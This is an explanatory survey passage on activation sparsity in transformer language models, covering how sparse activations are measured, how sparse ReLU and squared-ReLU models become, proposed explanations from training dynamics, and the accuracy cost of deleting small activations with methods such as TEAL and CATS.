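# What research on efficient inference shows about the cost of sparse activations in language models

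## What sparse activations are and how their cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (FFN), which processes each position separately. Every block reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. A feed-forward layer expands this vector into thousands of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the layer's neurons, and they are sparse if most are zero or close enough to zero to ignore.

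Engineers want sparse activations because a computer can skip work that involves a zero. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by the computation inside it, want them because a model that uses few neurons at a time might be easier to understand. The engineers' experiments are relevant to both goals because they measure how much worse a model gets when most of its neurons output zero.

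### The layer as a sum of neurons

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the plain feed-forward layer as a sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the layer's input vector and σ is the activation function. Neuron i has input weights kᵢ and output weights vᵢ. It computes the dot product of kᵢ and x (the pre-activation), applies σ, multiplies vᵢ by the result, and adds the product to the layer's output. If σ returns zero, the neuron adds nothing, so removing it would not change the layer's output for that token.

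Most current models use a gated FFN instead, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The gate, σ(gᵢ · x), multiplies a second projection that has no nonlinearity, usually called the up-projection. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, found that gated layers predicted held-out text better than plain ones of the same size. SwiGLU, the version with a SiLU gate, became standard, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A gated neuron can be inactive because of either its gate or its up-projection, so the sparsity of the gate and the sparsity of the product are different measurements.

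### Four rules applied to the same six neurons

A plain layer with six neurons might have pre-activations ranging from 2.0 to −3.0 for some token. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Squared ReLU applies ReLU and then squares the result. SiLU multiplies each value by its sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the value. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

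| Pre-activation | ReLU | Squared ReLU | SiLU | TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| −3.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |

Squared ReLU gives the same three zeros as ReLU but widens the range of the nonzero values, so the largest is now 400 times the smallest, up from 20 times. SiLU gives no zeros, and it is not monotonic, since its output for −1.0 is further from zero than its output for −3.0. GELU, the other smooth function in wide use, behaves similarly. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats ReLU, SiLU and GELU as members of one family, z · sigmoid(βz). A β of 1 gives SiLU, 1.7 gives a good approximation of GELU, and the curve approaches ReLU as β grows without limit.

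Unlike the others, TopK fixes the number of active neurons in advance, whereas with ReLU that number varies from token to token. Li and colleagues apply TopK after a ReLU, so none of the values it ranks are negative. Other researchers rank by absolute value, which on the SiLU column with k = 3 keeps the −0.27 and drops the 0.05.

### Exact zeros, negligible values and counts

The strictest definition of sparsity is the share of values that are exactly zero. By that definition, the ReLU column is 50% sparse and the SiLU column is 0% sparse. A looser definition also counts values close to zero, but the result then depends on the threshold. The SiLU column is 33% sparse with a threshold of 0.1 and 67% sparse with a threshold of 0.3.

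A good cut-off should depend on how much it harms the model's performance. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) measure each neuron by its whole contribution to the output, activation times output weights, because a small activation can still matter if its output weights are large. They drop the neurons that contribute least, allowing the same relative error in every layer, and raise that error until the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, explained below) is 1% worse. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule, keeping the largest entries until these make up a fraction p of the vector's total absolute value. With p at 0.9, this keeps four of the six SiLU values. They then look for the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original task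 accuracy, which they call the critical sparsity.

None of these figures can be substituted for a count of exact zeros, even for ReLU models. In one ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of active neurons was 61% lower by Luo and colleagues' measure than by the exact-zero count.

A percentage also doesn't show the active count, the number of neurons that are nonzero for a token in one layer. Li and colleagues found that an average of 2.7% of activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a Google text model with 3,072 neurons per layer. That is about 83 neurons per layer, but in a layer with 16,384 neurons the same percentage would be about 442, which gives a researcher many more neurons to interpret. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher count. Gating affects the count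 too, because a gated layer has three weight matrices where a plain one has two, and Shazeer cut the width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the size equal. At 5% active, the plain layer uses about 154 neurons and the gated layer about 102.

### Where the zeros sit and what they save

When a model generates text one token at a time, fetching weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a neuron in the FFN's hidden layer outputs zero, the machine can skip both steps for that neuron's output weights, because multiplying them by zero gives zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with OPT, an older family of ReLU models. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version, 97% of the hidden values are zero, and skipping them cuts the computation per token from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations.

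That is a saving of 32%, far short of 97%, because zeros in the hidden layer only reduce the work of the projection back down. The model must first compute the projection up to determine which values are zero. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the usual ways to skip more of the computation. In a gated layer, an engineer can compute the gate first, which is about a third of the layer's computation, and skip the rest for neurons whose gate is near zero. Alternatively, a small auxiliary network can predict which neurons will be silent, though it may predict wrongly.

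Other linear layers can also have sparse inputs. Mirzadeh and colleagues insert extra ReLUs just before the attention layer's projections and the FFN's up-projection, which together take about 55% of the computation. The residual stream stays dense, and only the copy that each of these layers reads becomes sparse. Making the residual stream sparse is harder, because every block adds to it and can overwrite a zero that an earlier block left. Papers that report "90% sparsity" may be referring to any of these places, and the cost may differ among them.

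Sparse activations differ from sparse weights, which pruning produces by setting some of a model's weights to zero for every input. A model with sparse activations keeps all its weights and uses a different subset for each token, so the three neurons that ReLU sets to zero in the table might have the largest activations on the next token. Luo and colleagues report that activation sparsity degrades a model considerably less than pruning does. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that it also suits hardware better, because a zero activation lets the hardware skip a whole row of weights, whereas pruning often leaves scattered zeros.

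### Why interpretability researchers want few active neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that large language models seem to have few neurons that each stand for one feature, which is a recognisable property of the input, such as being written in German. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and this makes a model harder to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds a causal test to the definition: intervening on the neuron must change the model's behaviour with respect to each of those concepts.

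A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Some neurons must then respond to more than one feature because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature once features outnumber neurons.

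Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. One network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

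In that experiment, sparsity is a property of the data and encourages superposition, whereas sparse neurons are a constraint on the network that researchers hope will discourage it. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by adding a penalty on the sum of absolute activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large for real models with a fixed number of neurons. But they also argued that the real limit is computation rather than the number of neurons, so a model with many more neurons, only a few of them active on a given token, might need less superposition. They left open how well this would work, and efficiency researchers have since built many models of roughly this kind.

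However, sparse activations do not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature, since a neuron that fires once in a thousand tokens can still fire for two unrelated reasons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, when features have perpendicular directions that don't align with the neurons. Whether sparsity makes neurons interpretable in practice has to be tested experimentally.

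### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

Researchers measure how much sparsity reduces a model's quality by comparing the sparse model with a stated dense model, which runs without the sparsity constraint. They most often compare cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token in a held-out text. It is measured in nats per token. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%.

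Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.5 nats gives a perplexity of about 12.2. Adding 0.01 nats to the loss raises perplexity by 1%, whereas a 1% rise in loss from 2.5 nats adds 0.025 nats and raises perplexity by 2.5%.

Both numbers depend on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so they are comparable only between models tested on the same text and with the same tokenizer. They also vary slightly from one training run to the next. Shazeer trained each design four times for a shorter period and found standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010 nats, so a gap of a few thousandths of a nat between two single runs may be due to chance.

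Accuracy on benchmark tasks is closer to what users care about than perplexity is, but the measured loss depends on the task. Luo and colleagues dropped weak neurons from ten models until perplexity had risen by 10%. Average scores fell by 0.45 points on commonsense questions and 3.64 on reading comprehension, so testing only commonsense questions would suggest that sparsity barely reduces accuracy. When perplexity rose by only 1%, the drops were 0.16 and 0.30 points.

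### Turning a loss gap into training compute

A gap of 0.05 nats is hard to interpret by itself. It is more tangible when expressed as training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. The gap then becomes the reduction in compute that would have left the dense model equally bad. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses this idea to compare training methods. If method A needs compute C to reach a given performance and method B needs C/f, then f is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A.

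The conversion relies on scaling laws, the empirical finding that loss falls as a power of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute removes. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes it as the entropy of natural text, the part that is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If L is the dense model's loss and L′ the sparse model's, then the sparse model performs like a dense one with this many times less compute:

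((L′ − E) / (L − E))^(1/α)

The quick version sets E to zero and α to 0.05. A loss 2% higher than the dense model's is then equivalent to losing a factor of 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, in compute. A 1% rise in perplexity at a loss of 2.5 nats is equivalent to losing about 8% of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from GELU to SwiGLU in a small transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.17, so a 2% higher loss would more than undo that improvement.

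The exponent of 0.05 is well supported as long as the floor E is zero. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, surveyed the literature and found values near 0.05 in nearly all fits without a floor. Their own models, with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, gave 0.048. When they allowed a floor, it came out at 1.05 nats and the exponent rose to 0.074. Gundlach and colleagues, working with much smaller models, set the floor at 1.9 and got an exponent of 0.093. The 2022 "Chinchilla" fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.154.

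Each exponent belongs with its own floor. Anyone who applied Chinchilla's 0.154 to the total loss would put the cost of a 2% gap at a factor of 1.14, which is far too low. With the pairs kept together, a 2% higher loss equals the following reductions in compute:

| Exponent and floor | Dense loss 3.0 | Dense loss 2.5 | Dense loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no floor | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.074, floor 1.05 | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
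| 0.154, floor 1.69 | 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 0.093, floor 1.9 | 1.8× | 2.4× | 37× |

At losses of 2.5 and above, the quick version is a tolerable approximation. Nearer the floor it understates the cost, possibly by a lot, because a small gap in total loss is then a large share of the loss that compute can still remove. The figure of 37 is not a credible estimate, since it extrapolates far beyond a fit on models of at most 29 million parameters, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the floor. Nobody knows the floor precisely. The estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collected range from 1.68 to 2.01 nats, partly because the datasets differ. Leaving the floor out doesn't solve the problem, because the fit gets worse. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a fit of loss against model size had almost ten times the squared error without a floor as with one.

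The result was also measured at only one scale. *Fast and Simplex* reports that most changes to a model's design shift the loss curve without changing its exponent, so a factor measured on small models carries over reasonably well to large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. A sparse model could similarly fall behind its dense counterpart as both grow, and comparing a single pair of small models would not show this.

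## How sparse ordinary ReLU models turn out to be

The simplest evidence comes from training a ReLU model in the usual way, without trying to make it sparse, and counting the zeros in its activations. Szatkowski and colleagues trace observations of this sparsity to 2011 in older kinds of network and to 2021 in transformers. Li and colleagues then studied it much more broadly in transformers.

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base to fill in missing stretches of web text. At the start, about half of each layer's hidden values (about 1,536) were nonzero, because random weights make positive and negative pre-activations equally likely. The share fell quickly and then levelled off, ending at an average of 2.7% (83 values). The final share ranged from 1.1% (34 values) in the sparsest layer to 12% (369 values) in the densest.

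Other transformers were similarly sparse. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier with layers of the same width, 6.3% of values were nonzero, or about 194 neurons. In BERT, an older text model, less than 10% were nonzero. T5 was about as sparse on held-out text as on its training text, and fine-tuning it to answer questions changed its sparsity little.

Larger models were sparser in percentage terms. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions was that sparse. Wider layers also had a smaller percentage of active neurons, but not a smaller number of them.

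### Rarely active or never active

A trained T5-Base uses different neurons for different inputs. If the same 3% of a layer's neurons fired on every token, the layer would be 97% sparse but equivalent to a narrow dense layer with some unused weights. Li and colleagues checked for this by running the model on 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, a few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, and roughly 93.5% fired on fewer than a tenth of them. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001%, or around four tokens. The other layers looked similar.

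That isn't true of every ReLU model. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. The larger sample can't explain the difference from T5, since it gave each neuron more chances to fire. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has more neurons than it needs for these. Some of the apparently dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample.

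Dead neurons inflate a layer's sparsity percentage. If 3% of a layer's values are nonzero and 70% of its neurons are dead, the remaining neurons are active 10% of the time on average. The number of active neurons doesn't have this problem, because removing the dead ones wouldn't change it.

### Recent measurements as active counts

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *BitSparse*. They wanted to save memory during training by storing only the nonzero activations. Their method has to reproduce every value exactly, so they counted only exact zeros.

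Zhu and colleagues measured two models with squared ReLU. They trained the first, a 162-million-parameter language model called Modded-NanoGPT, themselves. Its share of zero activations rose rapidly during training, from about 50% to 82%. The second, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, was already trained. It combines feed-forward and attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. On about a million tokens, 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero. This share varied little between passages, and was 91.8% in the densest of 256. It varied more between layers, from 86.5% to 97.2% among those listed individually.

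Converting these percentages into counts requires the layer widths. Nemotron-H's feed-forward layers have 21,504 neurons each, of which about 1,563 are active on average. For Modded-NanoGPT, Zhu and colleagues report 12 layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. If the feed-forward width is the usual four times 768, or 3,072, the weight matrices contain 162 million parameters in total, which matches the stated size. About 553 neurons would then be active per layer.

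Two other teams measured ordinary ReLU models as baselines for their own methods. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, found that fewer than 200 of the 2,053 neurons in each layer of a small language model were active. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained their own T5-Base and found it far denser than Li and colleagues' model.

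| Model | Measured by | Activation function | Neurons per layer | Nonzero | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Li and colleagues | ReLU | 3,072 | 2.7% | 83 |
| T5-Base | Peng and colleagues | ReLU | 3,072 | 29.9% | 919 |
| ViT-B/16 (images) | Li and colleagues | ReLU | 3,072 | 6.3% | 194 |
| 47M language model | Csordás and colleagues | ReLU | 2,053 | under 10% | under 200 |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162M | Zhu and colleagues | Squared ReLU | 3,072 | 18% | 553 |
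| Nemotron-H-8B | Zhu and colleagues | Squared ReLU | 21,504 | 7.3% | 1,563 |

The two T5-Base figures differ by a factor of eleven, although both teams trained for 100,000 steps on text from the same collection. Peng and colleagues don't explain the gap. Their model had a test loss of 4.88 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.8% for the correct token, so it may have learned much less than the other one. Whatever the cause, the architecture alone doesn't determine the figure, so it would be unwise to expect 2.7% from a new ReLU model.

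Nemotron-H has a smaller percentage of active neurons than Modded-NanoGPT but nearly three times as many per layer. Across its 24 feed-forward layers, about 37,500 neurons are active for each token, compared with about 6,600 in the smaller model. Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron would therefore involve thousands of neurons in either model.

Many of those neurons may contribute very little. In preliminary experiments, Peng and colleagues found that squared ReLU produced fewer exact zeros than ReLU and many small positive values. They suspect this is because squared ReLU's slope is close to zero for small inputs, so training does little to push those values all the way to zero. A count that ignored negligible values would probably be lower for both squared-ReLU models, but Zhu and colleagues did not need one.

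### What the zeros cost

These zeros appeared during normal training, so getting them sacrificed no accuracy. Skipping a multiplication by zero doesn't change the result, so the output quality is the same as when the model is run densely.

That comparison takes the choice of ReLU for granted. If a SwiGLU model trained on the same data would have reached a lower loss, then choosing ReLU made the model worse, and counting its zeros would not show this. Li and colleagues found that switching ViT from its usual GELU to ReLU lowered its accuracy on a classification task with about 21,000 categories from 47.78% to 47.58%. That drop is small, but ViT is an image model, and measuring the effect in language models requires training them with and without ReLU.

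A ReLU model might also perform better if it were less sparse. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, saw nearly 90% sparsity arise in GPT-nano, a very small language model, and asked whether that much sparsity hurts performance. They set the sparsity of four small architectures, three of them for images, to a range of levels. Performance was nearly flat up to about 70% sparsity and then dropped sharply. The curve they fitted to all the results implies a loss of about 11% of normalised performance at 90% sparsity. But a model forced to a given level may do worse than one that reached it without being forced, so this doesn't establish that the sparsity that arose naturally was harmful.

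### Sparsity when there is nothing to learn

Li and colleagues tested three related possible explanations for why trained models are sparse by training ViT on data with the relevant structure removed. One explanation is that the sparsity reflects the world itself. A picture of a dog has little to do with most of what an image model has learned, so most neurons would stay inactive.

The researchers first replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. When all the labels were random, the early layers were sparser than with the original labels and the later layers were denser, but no layer had more than 10% of its neurons active.

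Next they replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few somewhat denser, but the share of active neurons again stayed below 10% (about 307 neurons) in every layer.

A large network can memorise a fixed set of random examples, so sparsity might still have come from spare capacity. For the last test, Li and colleagues trained on random images with random labels and never repeated one, which left nothing to memorise. This test had the largest effect. The early layers again became sparser, but several middle layers rose to roughly 10% to 20% active, or about 300 to 600 neurons. That is considerably denser than normal, though still far below the 50% at which training starts.

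The data affects how sparse a model becomes, but a model can become very sparse even when its data has no structure. For interpretability, this means that sparsity alone is weak evidence that a neuron represents a meaningful feature. A network trained on random pixels and random labels has no meaningful image features to represent, yet its neurons are about as sparse as those of a useful model. Li and colleagues ran these controls only on an image model, and nobody in this group of studies repeated them on a language model.

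### The gradient at the first step

If the data doesn't cause the sparsity, the training process might. Li and colleagues proved that at the start of training, gradient descent tends to reduce every positive pre-activation in the last hidden layer. The argument is short when the loss is half the squared distance between the network's output f and the target y.

The output is a sum over neurons, f = Σⱼ σ(pⱼ) vⱼ, where pⱼ is neuron j's pre-activation, vⱼ its output weights and σ is ReLU. Suppose that neuron i is active, so pᵢ is positive. Raising pᵢ slightly moves the output in the direction vᵢ, and the loss changes at the rate (f − y) · vᵢ. Writing out f splits this into three terms:

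∂loss/∂pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(pⱼ) (vⱼ · vᵢ) + pᵢ |vᵢ|² − y · vᵢ

At initialization, the output weights are random with mean zero and unrelated to one another and to the target. The sum over other neurons and the term with y therefore both average to zero, since vᵢ is as likely to point against vⱼ or y as along it. This leaves pᵢ |vᵢ|², which is always positive. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers pᵢ.

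An untrained neuron that fires adds a random vector to the output. This is as likely to move the output away from the target as towards it, and it makes the output larger, which increases the error on average. Training can therefore reduce the loss immediately by lowering the activations of such neurons. A neuron that is already inactive on an input has zero gradient for that input, so training on it does not raise the neuron's activation in the same way.

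Li and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy loss. Here f is the vector of scores for the possible answers, and the gradient is (q − y) · vᵢ, where q is the vector of predicted probabilities. An active neuron raises the scores of the answers for which its output weights are positive, so those answers get more probability. This makes q · vᵢ positive on average, while y · vᵢ again averages to zero.

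The proof applies only to the first update. Training changes the output weights to fit the targets, so y · vᵢ no longer averages to zero. Once a neuron has become useful, this term can outweigh the others and increase its activation. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. It doesn't predict whether the decline should end with 40% of neurons active or 3%, or explain why, in practice, the decline continued well beyond the first step before levelling off.

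### Later explanations

Shvetsov and colleagues extend the result to every hidden layer of a ReLU network. They fold all the layers above the chosen one into a single matrix and show that its random weights have the properties the proof needs. They also describe how the effect could reinforce itself. Each layer after the first receives inputs from a ReLU, which are never negative, so a positive gradient on the pre-activations produces a positive gradient on the weights. Gradient descent then lowers the weights, which lowers the pre-activations and makes more neurons output zero. In their experiments, the weights did drift downwards, even on random data, except in the first layer, whose inputs can have either sign.

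The proof still covers only initialization, and the account fits transformers imperfectly. A transformer's feed-forward layer reads from the residual stream, which has positive and negative entries, so its input weights needn't drift in the same way. Batch normalization, a step in many image networks that re-centres the pre-activations, raises another difficulty. Shvetsov and colleagues found that it disrupts the drift, so removing it should make a network much sparser. But when Li and colleagues removed it from ResNet-18, the sparsity of most layers barely changed.

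Other explanations cover the whole of training and rely on flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Training tends to end in flat regions because noise and large steps carry the model out of sharp ones. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, a minimum is stable only if its largest curvature is at most 2/η, so larger steps require flatter minima (*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, 2025).

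Inactive neurons help make a minimum flat because, when a neuron's pre-activation is well below zero, a small change to its input weights doesn't affect the output. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain sparsity in deep networks. The idea fits well with Li and colleagues' finding that larger learning rates gave sparser activations in networks with a single hidden layer.

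In their 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues turn the link into an equation. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's activation, and x the layer's input. If the neuron is active, the gradient on its input weights is δᵢx, with squared length δᵢ²|x|². If it is silent, the gradient is zero. Adding up the squared gradients over the layer and dividing by their average size gives the number of active neurons:

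active count = (sum of squared gradients) / (average of δᵢ²|x|² over active neurons)

Peng and colleagues prove that the numerator, averaged over the training data, equals a measure of how sharp the loss is. Flatter minima therefore come with fewer active neurons, provided the denominator doesn't also shrink.

This equation is true of any ReLU layer, trained or not, so it can't by itself explain why training produces sparsity. The explanation depends on how the two quantities change. In vision transformers, Peng and colleagues found that both grew during training but the denominator grew faster, so the active count fell. By their measure, the loss surface became sharper, so "flat minima" is a slightly misleading name for what they observed. They say they have no theory of why the quantities behave this way.

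Li and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with artificial activation functions that have a flat stretch, like ReLU's, but at a nonzero output. In most layers, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat stretch, so most activations were constant but not zero. This suggests that training moves neurons into the region where they stop responding to small changes, whether or not their output there is zero, as it is in a ReLU model. They also saw pre-activations shift downwards in a BERT model with GELU. GELU has no such region near zero, so the shift produces many small values instead of exact zeros.

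## Deleting small activations from finished models

Most current models use SiLU or GELU, so almost none of their activations are exactly zero. Many are still very small, and a model might work about as well without them. To test this, researchers take a finished model, set its smallest activations to zero while it runs, and measure how much its accuracy falls. The test leaves the weights unchanged, so it needs no training and takes little compute to repeat on many models.

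### The top-p rule and critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues tested 13 models from three families with their top-p rule, which keeps only the largest entries that make up a fraction p of the total absolute value. Suppose a layer has ten neurons with these absolute values for some token:

4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04

The ten values add up to 10. With p at 0.95, the rule keeps the six largest, which add up to 9.6, so the vector becomes 40% sparse. With p at 0.9 it keeps five values (50% sparse), and with p at 0.8 it keeps three (70% sparse). If all ten values were equal, the rule would keep eight of them at a p of 0.8, so at the same p it deletes more from a vector with a few dominant entries.

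For each value of p, the researchers apply it to every layer, record the average sparsity, and score the model on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Suppose the dense model scores 70%, and the three settings above score 69.8%, 69.4% and 67%. Keeping 99% of the original accuracy requires a score of at least 69.3%, so the critical sparsity is 50%. TopK gave almost the same curves, so the results don't depend much on the choice of rule.

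### Critical sparsity by size and place

Researchers can delete small activations from four vectors in a gated FFN: the layer's input, the gate, the up-projection, and the product of the last two, which holds the neurons' final values. The table shows the critical sparsity of each vector in models that had only been pretrained. The last column shows how many neurons per layer are left at the product's critical sparsity.

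| Model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Product | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 23% | 33% | 50% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35% | 29% | 40% | 59% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 42% | 42% | 69% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 53% | 42% | 74% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28% | 27% | 29% | 44% | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 26% | 37% | 50% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 28% | 31% | 52% | 6,900 |
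| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42% | 17% | 29% | 47% | 2,600 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40% | 26% | 36% | 50% | 4,400 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39% | 40% | 43% | 71% | 3,200 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 37% | 43% | 61% | 7,400 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47% | 48% | 52% | 72% | 3,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54% | 40% | 52% | 66% | 9,500 |

The product has the highest critical sparsity in every model, which makes sense because it is small whenever either of its factors is small. Surprisingly, the gate has a lower critical sparsity than the layer's input in ten of the 13 models, even though SiLU shrinks the gate's negative values and the input has not passed through any such function.

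Larger models generally tolerate deleting a larger share of their activations, most clearly in the Gemma family. But their layers are also wider, so the number of neurons left tends to grow. Gemma 3 27B still needs about 5,600 neurons per layer, or roughly 345,000 across its 62 layers. Nemotron-H-8B, the squared-ReLU model that Zhu and colleagues measured, has layers of the same width but uses only about 1,563 neurons in each. Deletion therefore leaves researchers with far more neurons to study than they would have in Nemotron-H-8B, although some use TopK deletion to choose which neurons to interpret.

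Further training can change these figures without changing the architecture. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, the critical sparsity of the product is about ten points higher, at 84% and 62%. Szatkowski and colleagues' own figures show a decrease after instruction tuning for four of the six Qwen models, including a fall from 71% to 60% for the 3B model, although they describe the increase as consistent across architectures.

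They also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which generates a whole passage at once and refines it over many steps. It has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, but its critical sparsity averages 68%, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages cover different tasks, and LLaDA's advantage was slight on three tasks used to test both models. The researchers suggest that a model trained to remove noise is less affected by the noise that deleting activations adds.

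### Thresholds across the whole model

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduces TEAL, a method that aims to make models faster by making the inputs to every large weight matrix sparse, not just those in the FFN. TEAL first runs the model on ordinary text to find the threshold below which a chosen share of each vector's entries fall. When the model is in use, TEAL deletes every entry whose absolute value is below that threshold. The number of deletions can vary from token to token, but the average is close to the target on text similar to that used to set the threshold.

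Deleting the smallest entries does much less damage than deleting the same number at random. Liu and colleagues work this out for a vector whose entries follow a normal distribution and are independent of the weights. If a share p of the entries fall below the threshold, and the threshold is t standard deviations from zero, the relative error in the matrix's output is

√(p − 2tφ(t))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Deleting the smallest half gives an error of about 27%, compared with 71% for a random half. At 70% sparsity the error is about 47%. In Llama-3-8B, the inputs to the attention layer and the FFN look roughly normal. The product inside the FFN has more of its values close to zero, so it can lose more entries for the same error.

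TEAL uses this difference by giving each matrix its own sparsity. Within each transformer block, it repeatedly raises the sparsity of whichever matrix can be made sparser with the least added error, until the block as a whole reaches the target. This search takes less than an hour on one GPU for Llama-3-8B.

Liu and colleagues describe the damage at 40–50% sparsity as minimal. Llama-3-8B's average score on six tasks fell from 68.1% to 66.2% at 40% sparsity and 63.4% at 50%, and its perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 and 6.67 respectively. The damage looks larger in terms of training compute. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, 40% sparsity is equivalent to training with 1.9 times less compute, and 50% sparsity to four times less. These estimates are rough, and they are too low if the model's loss is already near a floor.

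Perplexity depends on where activations are deleted as well as on how many are deleted. CATS, an earlier method by Lee and colleagues (2024), deletes small gate values and leaves the attention layers alone. Making Llama-2-7B 25% sparse overall this way requires deleting 56% of the neurons' values, which raises perplexity from 5.07 to 5.52. Reaching 40% overall requires deleting 90% of them, which raises perplexity to 43.8. TEAL reaches 40% with a perplexity of 5.22 because it spreads the deletions over every matrix. CATS's higher perplexity is more relevant to interpretability, since a researcher who wants few active neurons gains little from zeros in the attention layers.

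### Attempts to go beyond 50%

Later methods try to choose the deletions better or to repair the damage. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates each input vector, then keeps only the k largest coordinates. It finds the rotation with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which the activations vary most, and merges the rotation into the weights to avoid extra computation. Because each rotated coordinate mixes many of the original ones, a zero there doesn't mean that a particular neuron is inactive.

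*ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses each weight matrix W to decide how many entries to delete from that matrix's input. It computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW and fits a power law to the largest ones. A heavier tail suggests that the matrix has learned more structure, so *ActTail* keeps more of its input entries.

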